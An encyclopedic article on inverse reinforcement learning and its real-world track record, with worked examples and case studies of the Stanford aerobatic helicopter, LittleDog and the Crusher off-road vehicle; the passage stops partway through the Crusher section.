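# Inverse reinforcement learning in real-world use and its track record

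## How a reward is inferred from behavior, and what counts as real-world use

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what someone is trying to achieve from a record of what they did. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which scores how desirable each situation or action is, and searches for behavior that collects as much reward as possible. IRL instead searches for a reward function that would explain the recorded behavior. Engineers have used it when showing a machine a task was easier than writing down the goal, while economists, doctors and biologists have used it to learn the goal itself.

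In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked which performance measures make a given control law optimal. Bellman and Kalaba had already solved some simple cases of a similar question in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control* (1963). In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell posed the problem for Markov decision processes, the standard model of sequential choice, and offered three algorithms for it.

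### The problem, on the way to work

A Markov decision process (MDP) can describe a driver's trip from home to the same office every morning. It has four parts. The states are the places where the driver can be, in this case intersections. The actions are the turns available at each one. The transition probabilities give the chance that an action leads to each possible next state. The result of an action is nearly certain on a road map, but much less certain for a robot on loose gravel. The reward scores each step, and the scores in this example are negative because the driver wants to avoid both extra minutes and extra turns. Many engineers flip the sign and call it a cost.

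A policy is a rule that specifies which way to turn at every intersection, or the probability of each turn. A trajectory is one complete trip, and a demonstration is a recorded trip, such as a GPS trace. A planner is an algorithm that searches for the trajectory with the highest reward. For example, the planner in a satellite navigation device takes a penalty for every road and returns the route with the lowest total penalty.

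An IRL algorithm takes a set of demonstrations and an MDP without its reward, and looks for a reward under which the demonstrations make sense. Most of the classic algorithms assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of a route such as its travel time, turns or tolls, so they only have to find a few weights.

Inferring a reward is useful because the reward can apply in situations the expert never demonstrated. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a Stanford textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a robot that learns to cross a city from an expert's routes. If the robot learns to turn right at a particular corner, it has no guidance at a corner the expert never visited, but it can apply a preference for fast roads with few stop signs anywhere.

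### Why many rewards fit the same behavior

Ng and Russell recognized at the outset that the main difficulty is that any observed policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every route equally good, including the one the driver took. Doubling all the weights also leaves the best route unchanged. A less obvious change to the rewards preserves the ranking of routes between the same two points. Suppose each intersection has an arbitrary height, and we add to each road's reward the height at its end minus the height at its start. Along any route, the additions cancel except for the heights at the two ends, so all routes from home to the office gain or lose the same amount.

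More data of the same kind does not make the reward identifiable. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch stress that even an observer with perfect information about optimal behavior could not identify it.

The ambiguity is harmless for some purposes. If a learner's trips average the same number of minutes and turns as the driver's, the two score equally under any weights on minutes and turns, including the driver's true weights. The learner can therefore perform as well as the driver even if it has inferred the wrong reward. The error becomes a problem when someone applies the reward in a new setting or treats it as a description of what the driver wants.

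Every practical algorithm needs a further criterion for choosing among the many possible rewards. Maximum margin planning, for example, selects a reward under which the demonstrated behavior scores better than the alternatives by a wide margin. The most common criterion in applied work drops the assumption that the driver always takes the best route.

### Maximum entropy IRL

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the demonstrator as someone who usually, but not always, prefers better routes. In their model the probability of a trajectory grows exponentially with its reward:

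P(trajectory) = exp(reward of the trajectory) / Z

Z is the sum of the same exponential over every possible trajectory, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Two routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and a route that is better by one unit is about 2.7 times as likely. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. Of all distributions over routes whose average minutes and turns match the driver's, the exponential one has the highest entropy, so it adds no preference beyond what is needed to match the records.

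This rules out the all-zero reward, which now predicts that the driver picks among all routes at random and so doesn't fit any driver who regularly favors certain routes. The overall scale of the weights now has a meaning too, since larger weights describe a more consistent driver. The reward can still be changed by adding heights to intersections, unless the choice of features prevents it.

The model compares whole routes, which affects the probabilities it assigns. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good routes between two points, two of which begin on the same road. Their model gives each route a probability of one third. A model that assigns probabilities turn by turn, judging each turn by the best route that follows it, gives half to the route that starts on a different road and a quarter to each of the others, only because of how the roads branch. The formula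 for route probabilities depends on predictable transitions. When actions have random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues multiply it by the transition probabilities, which gives an approximation.

Economists had independently developed an equivalent model, called dynamic discrete choice. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that it coincides with the maximum entropy model when both use the same scale. The two differ only in how they explain why the driver sometimes takes the worse route. Economists attribute this to passing reasons that the driver knows and the analyst does not, while maximum entropy IRL treats the choice itself as partly random. Records of states and actions cannot show which explanation is right.

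To fit the weights, the algorithm compares the demonstrations with what the model expects:

new weight = old weight + step size × (average amount of the feature in the demonstrations − average amount the model expects)

If the recorded trips contain more highway miles than the model predicts, the weight on highway miles goes up, and if they contain fewer turns, the weight on turns goes down. The adjustments stop when the recorded and predicted averages match. When transitions are deterministic, the fitting problem is convex, so any locally best answer is also the best overall.

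### A worked example

Let the reward of a route be −a × minutes − b × turns, with a and b unknown. The driver has two routes to the office, one of 23 minutes with one turn and one of 20 minutes with six turns, and takes the one-turn route on 80% of mornings. Odds of four to one mean that its reward exceeds the other's by ln 4, about 1.39:

−3a + 5b = ln 4

One equation cannot determine two unknowns. A driver with a = 0 and b ≈ 0.28 is indifferent to time and mildly dislikes turning, while one with a = 1 and b ≈ 0.88 has a considerable dislike of both long drives and turns. Both pairs of values reproduce the 80% exactly, but they lead to different choices if the one-turn route takes 30 minutes instead of 23. The driver who is indifferent to time would still take it on 80% of mornings, and the driver with a = 1 would take it on fewer than one in a hundred.

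The update rule still returns an answer, though an odd one. Starting from zero weights, the model predicts that the driver will use both routes equally, for an average of 21.5 minutes and 3.5 turns. The recorded trips average 22.4 minutes and 2 turns, so the rule raises the weight on minutes and lowers the weight on turns until it settles at a ≈ −0.12 and b ≈ 0.20. These values describe a driver who dislikes turns and likes spending more time in the car, and the records are consistent with this reward.

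Now roadworks slow the one-turn route to 26 minutes, and the driver begins to split evenly between it and the 20-minute, six-turn route. Even odds mean equal rewards:

−6a + 5b = 0

Subtracting this from the earlier equation leaves 3a = ln 4, so a ≈ 0.46 and b ≈ 0.55. To the driver, a turn is as undesirable as b/a = 1.2 extra minutes of travel. The roadworks made it possible to find these values, which more mornings on the old roads could not have done. Cao and colleagues show that, for entropy-based models in general, demonstrations of the same reward in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity.

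Once both weights are known, the model can predict a choice that the driver has never faced. Suppose one route takes 22 minutes with one turn and another takes 20 minutes with four turns. By choosing the first, the driver gains 3b for avoiding three turns and loses 2a for spending two more minutes. The difference is about 0.74 in favor of the one-turn route, so the model predicts that the driver will choose it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.74)), or about 68%.

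With real records, the 80% would itself be an estimate. If it came from 16 mornings out of 20, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%, and the weights would be similarly uncertain. The model also assumes that the driver knew about both routes. A driver who had never heard of the six-turn route would appear to strongly dislike turning. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of IRL and related methods in transport, warn that when the reward is flexible, the effects of unavailable alternatives, observation errors and congestion can be mistaken for preferences in this way.

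### The loop, and the planner inside it

You can infer the reward by hand when there are only two routes. On a real map, most IRL algorithms start with a guess at the reward, then repeatedly plan with it to find the behavior it implies, compare that behavior with the demonstrations, and adjust the reward.

The planning step takes the most computation because Z is a sum over every possible route, and the number of routes grows rapidly with distance. On a street grid, a driver going ten blocks east and ten blocks north without doubling back can choose among 184,756 routes. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them all with an algorithm that works backward from the destination and computes, for each point on the map, a single number that summarizes all the ways of continuing from there. Ratios of these numbers give the probability of each turn. A forward pass from the starting point then uses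 these probabilities to calculate how often each road is expected to be used, which gives the average features used in the update rule.

One backward and one forward pass take much less computation than listing all the routes, but both must be repeated for every destination each time the weights are adjusted. A hundred adjustments over trips to a thousand destinations require a hundred thousand rounds of planning, and the Pittsburgh road network in the 2008 paper had more than 300,000 road segments. Tran and colleagues list this repeated planning among the main limitations of such models at scale. The remedies they describe include compressing the road graph, starting each calculation from the result of the last one, and learning approximate values that serve many destinations at once. Ziebart and colleagues took a simpler approach and considered only a smaller class of reasonably good routes.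 In robotics, the planning step can take more computation than a search over a map, because each guess at the reward may require training a new policy by reinforcement learning.

### Two alternatives that skip the loop

Direct imitation, also known as behavior cloning, trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's actions without inferring a reward. For the driver, this means fitting a model to the records that predicts the turn taken at each intersection. It needs no planner and no list of features that the driver might care about. Its best-known weakness is that small errors can compound, because each one takes the policy a little further from the situations in the records.

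Preference learning fits a reward or a policy to people's choices between alternatives. An analyst might show the driver two routes on a screen and ask which is better, without anyone having to drive them. The usual statistical model for the answers is the formula from the worked example, in which the odds depend on the difference between the two rewards. Fitting a reward to comparisons requires no planning, because both alternatives are given. With a demonstration, the alternatives are everything else the driver could have done, and the algorithm needs a planner to work them out.

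### Three levels of real-world use

Researchers often describe an IRL method as applied to real data, real robots or real users, and these phrases cover very different tests.

In a recorded-data study, the researchers fit a reward to some of the logged behavior and check how well the model predicts the rest, without letting it control anything. For the driver, that would mean fitting a and b on the mornings from January to October and predicting those of November. A good score shows that the model predicts these people, on these roads, making the kinds of choices already in the log. Tran and colleagues treat such evidence as support for only that narrow claim. They ask for tests in changed settings before anyone says that a model generalizes, and for interventions, or data generated from a known reward, before anyone says that it has recovered what people want. They report that transport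 research still has little evidence from interventions or from transfer between road networks. The weights on minutes and turns may predict every November morning correctly and still not show how the driver would respond to a new toll, because the driver has never had to trade money against time.

In a field trial, the learned reward guides a real system, such as a robot on a hillside or an app that suggests routes to drivers, while the developers supervise. A trial can expose faults that don't show up in a log, because the system's choices affect what happens next. For example, the planner may find a route that scores well but that no reasonable person would drive. However, the developers pick the site, the weather and the hours, an operator may step in, and the number of runs tends to be small. A successful trial shows that the method can work under those conditions, but a few dozen supervised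 runs can hardly establish how often it would fail in ordinary use.

Service use means routine operation in a product or service, with customers who did not sign up for an experiment. It shows that an organization found the method good, cheap and reliable enough to keep running, which no trial can establish. If the operator gives the new system to a random part of its users and the old one to the rest, it can also measure how much the change helps. Service use is weaker evidence about the learned reward itself, because a finished product also uses hand-written rules, traffic forecasts and safety checks, and may do well because of them. Often only the operator has the figures. When many people follow the same advice, they also change the traffic it was based on, and a reward inferred from individual drivers leaves out this effect.

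## The Stanford helicopter and how much of its flying came from inferred rewards

A radio-controlled helicopter at Stanford University that flew stunts under computer control was an early application that drew attention to IRL. Arora and Doshi write in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that IRL learned an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, and that reinforcement learning then used this reward to teach the helicopter advanced maneuvers. The Stanford researchers give a different account in their own papers. They ran an IRL algorithm, found that the reward weights it produced were often unsafe to fly, and chose the weights by hand. For the hardest stunts, they later used the pilot's demonstrations to infer a flight path rather than a reward.

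### Matching the expert's feature counts

The IRL algorithm came from Abbeel and Ng's 2004 paper, *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their motivating example was highway driving, where a good driver trades off speed, following distance, lane choice and many other factors. Both knew how to drive, but they doubted they could give each factor a numerical weight.

Their method compares policies by their feature expectations. A feature expectation is the total amount of a feature that a policy accumulates over an average trajectory, with later steps counting for less. If the reward is a weighted sum of k features, a policy's expected total reward is the same weighted sum of its feature expectations:

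expected reward = w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + … + wₖμₖ

Here the w's are the weights and the μ's are the feature expectations. If the learner's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's, its expected reward differs from the expert's by at most ε, for any true weights whose absolute values sum to at most one.

The algorithm reaches such a policy by repeating a short loop:

1. Start with any policy and estimate its feature expectations.
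2. Find the weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin. This is the IRL step.
3. If the margin is no more than ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop ends after a limited number of rounds, which grows only slightly faster than the number of features. The guarantee covers the finished collection of policies, not each policy in it. If an expert spends half of each drive in the left lane and half in the right, and the collection has one policy that always keeps left and another that always keeps right, tossing a coin before each drive to choose between them matches the expert's averages, although no single drive looks like the expert's. Alternatively, a person can look through the policies and pick an acceptable one,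 as Abbeel and Ng did in their driving tests.

They tested the algorithm only in simulation. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, it approached the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than methods that copied the expert's actions. In a highway simulator with 15 features, one of the authors drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including hitting as many cars as possible. The learned policies roughly reproduced every style. In the collision style, the human driver spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, compared with 32% for the learned policy.

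Two minutes of driving is also far too little data for the paper's guarantee to apply. For 15 features, the paper's formula shows that about 19,000 demonstrations are enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the learner falls short of the expert by at most a tenth of the maximum possible reward. The theorem therefore does not explain the good results in the simulator, which are an experimental finding.

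### A model, a cost and a controller

The Stanford group had flown a helicopter upside down in a steady hover by December 2003, according to the university's project page. The first flips, rolls and funnels followed in 2006. In a flip, the helicopter rotates forward through a full circle while staying roughly in place, and a roll is the same movement sideways. In a funnel, it tilts steeply and flies sideways around a circle with its tail or nose pointing at the center. *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, by Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, describes how they controlled a competition model about 1.4 meters long.

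They first built a dynamics model, which predicts how the helicopter will accelerate given its current motion and the positions of its four controls. They chose the form of the equations from physics and fitted the coefficients to recorded flights. For rolling, leaving out random disturbances, the equation is:

roll acceleration = B × roll rate + C × stick position + D

B describes how the rotation damps itself, C describes how strongly the stick acts, and D is a constant offset. Five minutes of data, all from upright flight, was enough for the flips and rolls. For the funnels, the researchers had to fly a first controller, add the new data to the model and design another controller, then repeat those steps once more.

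For the cost function, they specified a target trajectory for each maneuver by hand and penalized departures from it. The function's 24 features were the squares of errors in quantities such as position, velocity and orientation, of the control inputs, of changes in those inputs from one moment to the next, and of running totals of past errors. Because the errors are squared, the function penalizes a two-meter error four times as heavily as a one-meter error.

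The weights on these features determine how hard the controller corrects. Suppose a helicopter is two meters off target and can move back by u meters in one step, with a total penalty of q(2 − u)² + ru², where q weights the remaining error and r weights the correction. The penalty is smallest when u = 2q/(q + r), so the controller moves the helicopter back 1 meter if the weights are equal and 1.6 meters if q is four times r. With poorly balanced weights, Abbeel and colleagues' early controllers switched rapidly between low and high inputs on the real helicopter, so the team added the penalty on changes in the inputs.

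The planner was differential dynamic programming (DDP). When the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic, a computer can quickly find the exact best controller by working backward from the end of the maneuver. For each moment, this controller sets how far to move each control in response to each error. A helicopter's dynamics are not linear, so DDP approximates them with linear equations around a trajectory and solves the simpler problem. It then computes the trajectory the new controller would fly and approximates the dynamics again around that trajectory.

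This process failed at first for the flips and rolls because the hand-drawn targets were too far from anything the helicopter could fly. The researchers fixed this by starting with a fictitious helicopter that followed the target automatically and gradually replacing it with the real one.

### Weights that were unsafe to fly

To weight the 24 features, Abbeel and colleagues recorded a pilot's flight and ran the 2004 algorithm on it. They report that the intermediate weights it generated were often unsafe to fly. They describe no particular failures, but the 2004 guarantee does not rule them out, since an intermediate policy may behave quite unlike the expert. A bad policy can crash a real helicopter, whereas it does no damage in a driving simulator.

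The researchers therefore chose the weights themselves. Over a small number of rounds, they looked for the features on which the controller differed most from the pilot and adjusted the weights on those features. They described this as following the "philosophy" of the algorithm rather than its strict formulation.

For the flip, Abbeel and colleagues spent about an hour setting the cost weights by hand until the controller could flip indefinitely in simulation. On the real helicopter the controller oscillated, unlike the pilot's flips, so they raised the penalty on changes in the inputs. This produced the final controller, and they used the same cost weights for the rolls. An engineer unfamiliar with IRL might well have made the same correction. They report no comparison with ordinary tuning, so it is hard to say how much the procedure helped.

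"An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight" gives no separate account of the weights for the funnels, the most accurate of the 2006 maneuvers. The helicopter flew twelve circuits of a circle five meters in radius, tail inward, at 5.3 meters per second. Its root-mean-square error, an average that counts large errors more heavily, was 1.5 meters in position and 15 degrees in heading. Expert pilots can keep this up for one or two circuits at most. The choice of features mattered as well as the weights. Without the penalty on accumulated heading error, the heading was off by 20 to 40 degrees and the controllers often failed entirely.

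### Inferring a flight path instead of a reward

Drawing the targets by hand soon became the main obstacle. With the 2006 method, the helicopter flew flips and rolls reliably, but only at the level of a novice pilot. It failed repeatedly at the tic-toc, in which the helicopter points its tail at the ground and swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum. The helicopter's pitch, thrust and movement interact in such complicated ways that the researchers could not draw a path it could fly.

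The researchers took the target trajectory from the pilot's demonstrations. In *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008) assume that the pilot intends the same trajectory each time but misses it in different ways, so several flawed attempts together reveal the intended one. According to *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, Abbeel, Coates and Ng's 2010 summary of the whole project, the pilot typically flew about ten demonstrations of a maneuver, and they used the best five or so.

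Simply averaging the demonstrations does not work, because the pilot flies each one at a slightly different pace. If one helicopter is upside down at the moment when another has already come upright, their average is a helicopter on its side. The algorithm instead treats every demonstration as a noisy copy of one hidden trajectory, played at an uneven speed. It works as follows:

1. Stretch the demonstrations evenly, as a first guess at how they line up in time.
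2. Estimate the hidden trajectory that best accounts for all of them and roughly obeys the dynamics model, together with the amount of noise.
3. Shift the timing of each demonstration, moment by moment, so that it fits the estimated trajectory as closely as possible.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

This is a form of expectation-maximization, a standard technique for fitting a model when some of its variables are hidden. The researchers could also add advice like that given to novice pilots, such as that a good flip stays in one place. The algorithm then treated the pilot's slow drift across the field as a mistake and removed it from the target.

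Aligning the demonstrations also improved the dynamics model. The general model got vertical acceleration wrong by up to 3 g in some maneuvers, in part because it ignored the air the helicopter stirs up. After alignment, the same errors appeared at the same points in every demonstration, so the researchers could fit a local correction for each part of the maneuver.

The controller tracked the inferred trajectory with a quadratic cost, much as in 2006, but it now replanned the next two seconds of flight 20 times a second. (The group had called its planner DDP, but noted in 2010 that the technically correct name was Gauss–Newton LQR, a close relative that leaves out one term.) Abbeel and colleagues found in these later flights that a fairly wide range of reward functions worked well, probably because the helicopter could very nearly fly the inferred path. If a target path is impossible to fly,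 the controller has to accept some errors to avoid others, and the reward weights determine which. With a flyable target, it can keep all the errors small at once, so the better target made the weights, which IRL is meant to find, much less important.

In a short earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Demonstrations*, Coates, Abbeel and Ng distinguish this method from IRL because IRL assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features, while their reward is defined by a trajectory. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since a trajectory and a penalty for leaving it form a reward function, and the 2010 paper presents the trajectory algorithm under the heading "Learning a Reward Function from Multiple Demonstrations."

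The practical difference is how far the result generalizes. Abbeel and Ng observed in 2004 that penalizing departures from a demonstrated path suits only tasks that repeat that path. It would not work on a highway, where the traffic is different every time. A trajectory for a tic-toc is also useless for a loop. For longer missions, the 2010 paper proposes building a library of maneuvers and having a separate planner sequence them.

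### Airshows and emergency landings

With the new method, the helicopter flew a tic-toc on the first attempt. By November 2007 it was flying an entire airshow, with loops, stall turns, flips, rolls and a tic-toc in rapid sequence. The root-mean-square position error was 3.29 meters in the first airshow and fell to 1.75 meters after the researchers added data from the autonomous flights to the dynamics model. During in-place rolls, the standard deviation of the helicopter's position was about 2.3 meters, compared with 4.6 meters under the 2006 method. Both the target trajectory and the dynamics model had changed between the two methods, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed to the improvement.

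The pilot agreed that the computer's flying was better than the demonstrations. This is one expert's opinion, but it is useful because the error figures measure how far the helicopter was from a trajectory that the algorithm itself had inferred. A controller could therefore score well by closely following a bad trajectory.

Two later feats depended less on the trajectory algorithm. One was autorotation, the emergency procedure for landing a helicopter without engine power, in which air flowing up through the rotor keeps it spinning. The researchers picked the targets themselves, using typical speeds from the pilot's glides and, for the final slowdown near the ground, a slowed version of the pilot's best attempt. The helicopter landed this way 25 times without damage. The other was chaos, a maneuver in which the helicopter flips repeatedly while spinning around its vertical axis, here at about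 320 degrees per second. The pilot demonstrated only ordinary flips, and a redesigned controller added the spin.

All of these flights were field trials. The main computer and the cameras that tracked the helicopter during aerobatics stayed on the ground, and the computer's commands reached the helicopter only while a safety pilot held down a switch. Even 25 successful landings out of 25 are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 11%.

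### How accurate the usual description is

Arora and Doshi are right that the reward had 24 features, that the researchers applied an IRL algorithm to a recorded flight, and that reinforcement learning produced the controllers. But they are wrong about the reward weights used in flight, which people chose. Their description also fits only the 2006 maneuvers. The airshows for which the project is best known came from a method that its inventors contrasted with IRL. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) also presents the helicopter as a machine that learned to fly from a reward inferred by IRL.

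The Stanford papers made it easy to overstate IRL's role. The conclusion of the 2006 paper credits "apprenticeship learning algorithms" with determining the reward function, and a reader has to go back to the section on the reward to learn that the authors set the weights by hand. The term is also broad. *Apprenticeship Learning for Helicopter Control*, a 2009 overview, uses it for learning the dynamics model, the target trajectories and the reward parameters from demonstrations, so a reader who treats the term as a synonym for IRL will credit IRL with all three.

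The helicopter is good evidence that a machine can learn very difficult maneuvers from demonstrations, but weak evidence that an IRL algorithm can produce a reward that is safe to use without changes. The researchers report trying an unmodified reward only once, and they had to intervene. They kept IRL's practice of comparing the controller with the pilot feature by feature, and used it to decide which weight to change next.

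### Aerobatic drones today

The thesis *Trajectory Learning for Highly Aerobatic Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* applies the same trajectory algorithm to a fixed-wing aircraft. Work on agile drones has mostly used reinforcement learning in simulation instead. According to Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, this approach has produced racing drones that outperform expert human pilots, and most such work relies on rewards that engineers write by hand.

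Stunts are harder to score than races because their quality is partly a matter of taste. Merk and colleagues at the University of Zurich found that hand-written rewards for acrobatic flight agreed with human judgment only 60.7% of the time, when guessing between two flights would be right about half the time. They instead used preference learning, with several neural networks that each fit a reward to an annotator's choices between simulated flights. Where the networks disagree, the method makes less confident predictions and gives the drone a bonus for exploring.

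The researchers trained the policy entirely in simulation and then flew it on a real 220-gram quadrotor, which performed continuous loops and a vertical figure eight. In simulation, their method reached 88.4% of the performance of a policy trained directly on the hand-written reward, compared with 55.2% for a standard preference method. They measured performance with a program that applied the hand-written reward, not with human judges, so these percentages do not show how well the method captures human taste. The method's practical advantage over the Stanford approach is that it does not require a pilot who can fly the stunt.

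## Walking and off-road robots that learned the cost of terrain

The Stanford helicopter could follow an inferred flight path because a stunt is the same movement every time. A robot crossing unfamiliar ground has no such path, so its planner needs a cost for every patch it might cross. From 2006 on, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Stanford learned these costs from demonstrations for LittleDog, a small walking robot, and Crusher, a large off-road vehicle. Crusher drove hundreds of kilometers using learned costs, and its developers compared them directly with costs engineers tuned by hand.

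### Why engineers tuned costs by hand

Early outdoor robots classified ground as either passable or impassable. This fails in rough country, where slopes, ditches and bushes vary in size. Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010), in *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain*, point out that a robot that treats all passable ground alike will be either too aggressive or too cautious. A cost function makes finer distinctions by assigning each patch of ground a number based on measurements such as its slope and vegetation density.

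The costs assigned to terrain determine, for example, how far the robot should push through dense vegetation to avoid a small ditch. People who drive well off-road can show their preferences by driving, but they are not good at explaining them. Engineers therefore wrote a formula for the costs, watched how the robot drove, and kept revising the formula. Silver and colleagues describe this as one of the "black arts" of mobile robotics. A patch of terrain can have dozens of measurements with no obvious relation to its cost, and the tuning may have to start again whenever someone changes the software that produces the measurements.

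### Maximum margin planning

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, proposed computing the costs from example paths. As in most early IRL, their cost is a weighted sum of features. An expert shows a path between two points, and the algorithm looks for weights that make it cheaper than every other path between the same points. If the expert's path only had to be no more expensive than the others, weights of zero would do, so the method requires a margin:

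cost of the expert's path ≤ cost of any other path − loss of that other path

The loss measures how far the other path departs from the expert's. The simplest version counts the patches on that path that the expert did not visit. A path that strays by one patch has to cost only slightly more than the expert's, while a completely different path has to cost much more. Multiplying all the weights by a large number would widen every margin without changing any route, so the algorithm also favors small weights. Because experts are not perfectly consistent, it allows violations of the margin but penalizes them.

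This gives one constraint for every possible path, far too many to list. But if the expert's path satisfies the constraint for the path with the lowest cost minus loss, it satisfies all the others too. An ordinary planner can find that path after the algorithm subtracts the loss from the cost of each patch. The subtraction puts the expert's path at a disadvantage during training, because it makes the costs of wrong paths look lower than they are.

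The algorithm then raises the weights on features that are more common on the planner's path and lowers the weights on features more common on the expert's path. Maximum entropy IRL makes a similar adjustment, but it compares the expert's path with an average over all routes. Maximum margin planning needs only the best route, so it can use fast planners such as A*, which return only that route.

Ratliff and colleagues tested the method on maps, without a robot. They trained the planner twice on the same region, once with paths that kept to the road and once with paths that seemed chosen to stay hidden. In a separate region, the planner reproduced whichever behavior it had learned.

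### LEARCH on a small grid

A weighted sum works only if someone has designed good features. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, in *Learning to Search*, present a successor called LEARCH that can learn more complicated cost functions. It works as follows:

1. Start with the same cost for every patch.
2. Subtract the loss and run the planner.
3. Label each patch on the planner's path "raise" and each patch on the expert's path "lower."
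4. Fit a function that predicts these labels from the features of the patches. It can be linear, a decision tree or a small neural network.
5. Add a fraction of this function to the logarithm of the cost, then return to step 2.

Where the two paths cross the same kind of ground, the labels cancel. Step 4 extends the correction to ground that neither path crossed, because all patches with similar features change together. Working with the logarithm of the cost keeps every cost above zero, which A* and many other planners require.

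Suppose a robot has to get from start to goal on this strip of ground, moving one cell at a time and never diagonally:

| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grass | grass | grass | grass | grass |
| start | bush | bush | bush | goal |

The straight route crosses three cells of bush, and the detour crosses five cells of grass. The expert takes the detour. The straight route has three cells that the expert did not visit, so its loss is 3, and the detour must become cheaper by at least that much. Let each round multiply the cost of bush by 1.2 and divide the cost of grass by 1.2:

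| Rounds completed | Grass cell | Bush cell | Straight route | Detour | Straight route minus detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 | −2.00 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 1.20 | 3.60 | 4.17 | −0.57 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 1.44 | 4.32 | 3.47 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 1.73 | 5.18 | 2.89 | 2.29 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 2.07 | 6.22 | 2.41 | 3.81 |

After two rounds, a planner without the handicap would already choose the detour. With the handicap, the algorithm continues until the fourth round, when the difference exceeds 3. By then, the cost of a bush cell is 4.3 times that of a grass cell.

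The demonstration shows only that bush is at least 5/3 as costly as grass. An expert who considered it twice as costly would have taken the same detour, so this is the ambiguity of IRL again. More demonstrations narrow the range of possible ratios. If the expert elsewhere drives through one cell of bush when the way around is three cells of grass, the ratio is at most 3. When Silver and colleagues generated example paths from a known cost function, each added path improved LEARCH's predictions on new routes, though by less and less.

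### LittleDog

LittleDog is a four-legged robot built by Boston Dynamics, with three motors in each leg. Several research teams programmed it to cross boards of artificial rocks. To demonstrate a full crossing, an expert would have to choose a good foothold for every step, which is hard even for someone who knows the robot well.

Kolter, Abbeel and Ng's 2007 paper, *Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning, with Application to Quadruped Locomotion*, split the problem between two planners, one that chose a rough path for the body and one that chose footsteps along it. The expert could advise either one. For the body, this meant drawing a path across the board. For the feet, the researchers looked for moments when the robot stepped in a poor place and marked a better foothold, which should then score higher than any other within reach. The score of a body position was the average score of the footholds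 around its four feet. Both planners therefore used the same weights, and the algorithm could fit those weights to both kinds of advice at once with a margin method like the one above.

The training data consisted of one path and 20 footsteps on a fairly easy board, and took about 10 minutes to collect. Kolter and colleagues then timed the robot on that board and on a much harder one:

| Advice used | Training board | Harder board |
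|---|---|---|
| Path and footsteps | 31.0 seconds | 35.3 seconds |
| Footsteps only | 33.5 seconds | 45.7 seconds |
| Path only | fell | fell |
| None | 40.3 seconds | fell |

When the robot learned from footsteps alone, it took a very roundabout route across the harder board. It fell even on the training board when it learned from the path alone, though it had crossed that board without any learning. One path evidently contains too little information about where to put a foot.

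The team had earlier spent several weeks tuning a controller by hand. None of the hand-tuned versions did significantly better than the learned controller, and many did substantially worse. The comparison slightly favors the learned controller, since the weeks of tuning may have taught the researchers which features to give the algorithm. The researchers also estimate that it was on par with the best controllers from other institutions, whose fastest public run on comparable terrain took 39 seconds. They report crossing times but not success rates, so the results don't show how often the robot would fall in repeated crossings. Conditions were also favorable, because a motion capture system tracked the robot's position and a desktop computer did the calculations.

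Other teams learned foothold costs in different ways. Ratliff and colleagues trained LEARCH on steps taken while a person steered LittleDog by remote control. For each step, their planner scored 961 possible next footholds, and it learned the person's preference for cracks in the rock that held the foot firmly. *Learning locomotion over rough terrain using terrain templates* (2009) replaced hand-designed features with templates, small height maps of the ground under a foothold. In *Optimization And Learning For Rough Terrain Legged Locomotion* (2011), Zucker, Ratliff and colleagues used an expert's preferences among footsteps and report that a simple form of IRL removed much of the work of engineering costs.

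The foothold costs were only one part of these controllers. Zucker and colleagues attribute their controller's robustness to constant replanning, reflexes and feedback control. Kalakrishnan, Buchli and colleagues combined learned foothold choices with body-movement optimization and foot-force control in *Fast, Robust Quadruped Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*. *The Stanford LittleDog* (Kolter and Ng, 2010) emphasizes rapid recovery as much as learning. A fast crossing by one of these later systems is therefore only indirect evidence that its foothold costs were good.

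### Crusher's maps

Crusher was a six-wheeled vehicle that could climb over large boulders and through deep ditches. It was part of a program run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. According to *Learning for Autonomous Navigation* (Bagnell, Bradley and colleagues, 2010), the program aimed to have a robot travel safely and as fast as possible between waypoints 0.2 to 2 kilometers apart in wild terrain.

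The vehicle used satellite images and aerial scans that covered the whole area in advance, along with onboard cameras and lasers that showed the ground nearby. The overhead and onboard data each needed their own cost function. For the overhead data, an expert could demonstrate routes by drawing them on a satellite image.

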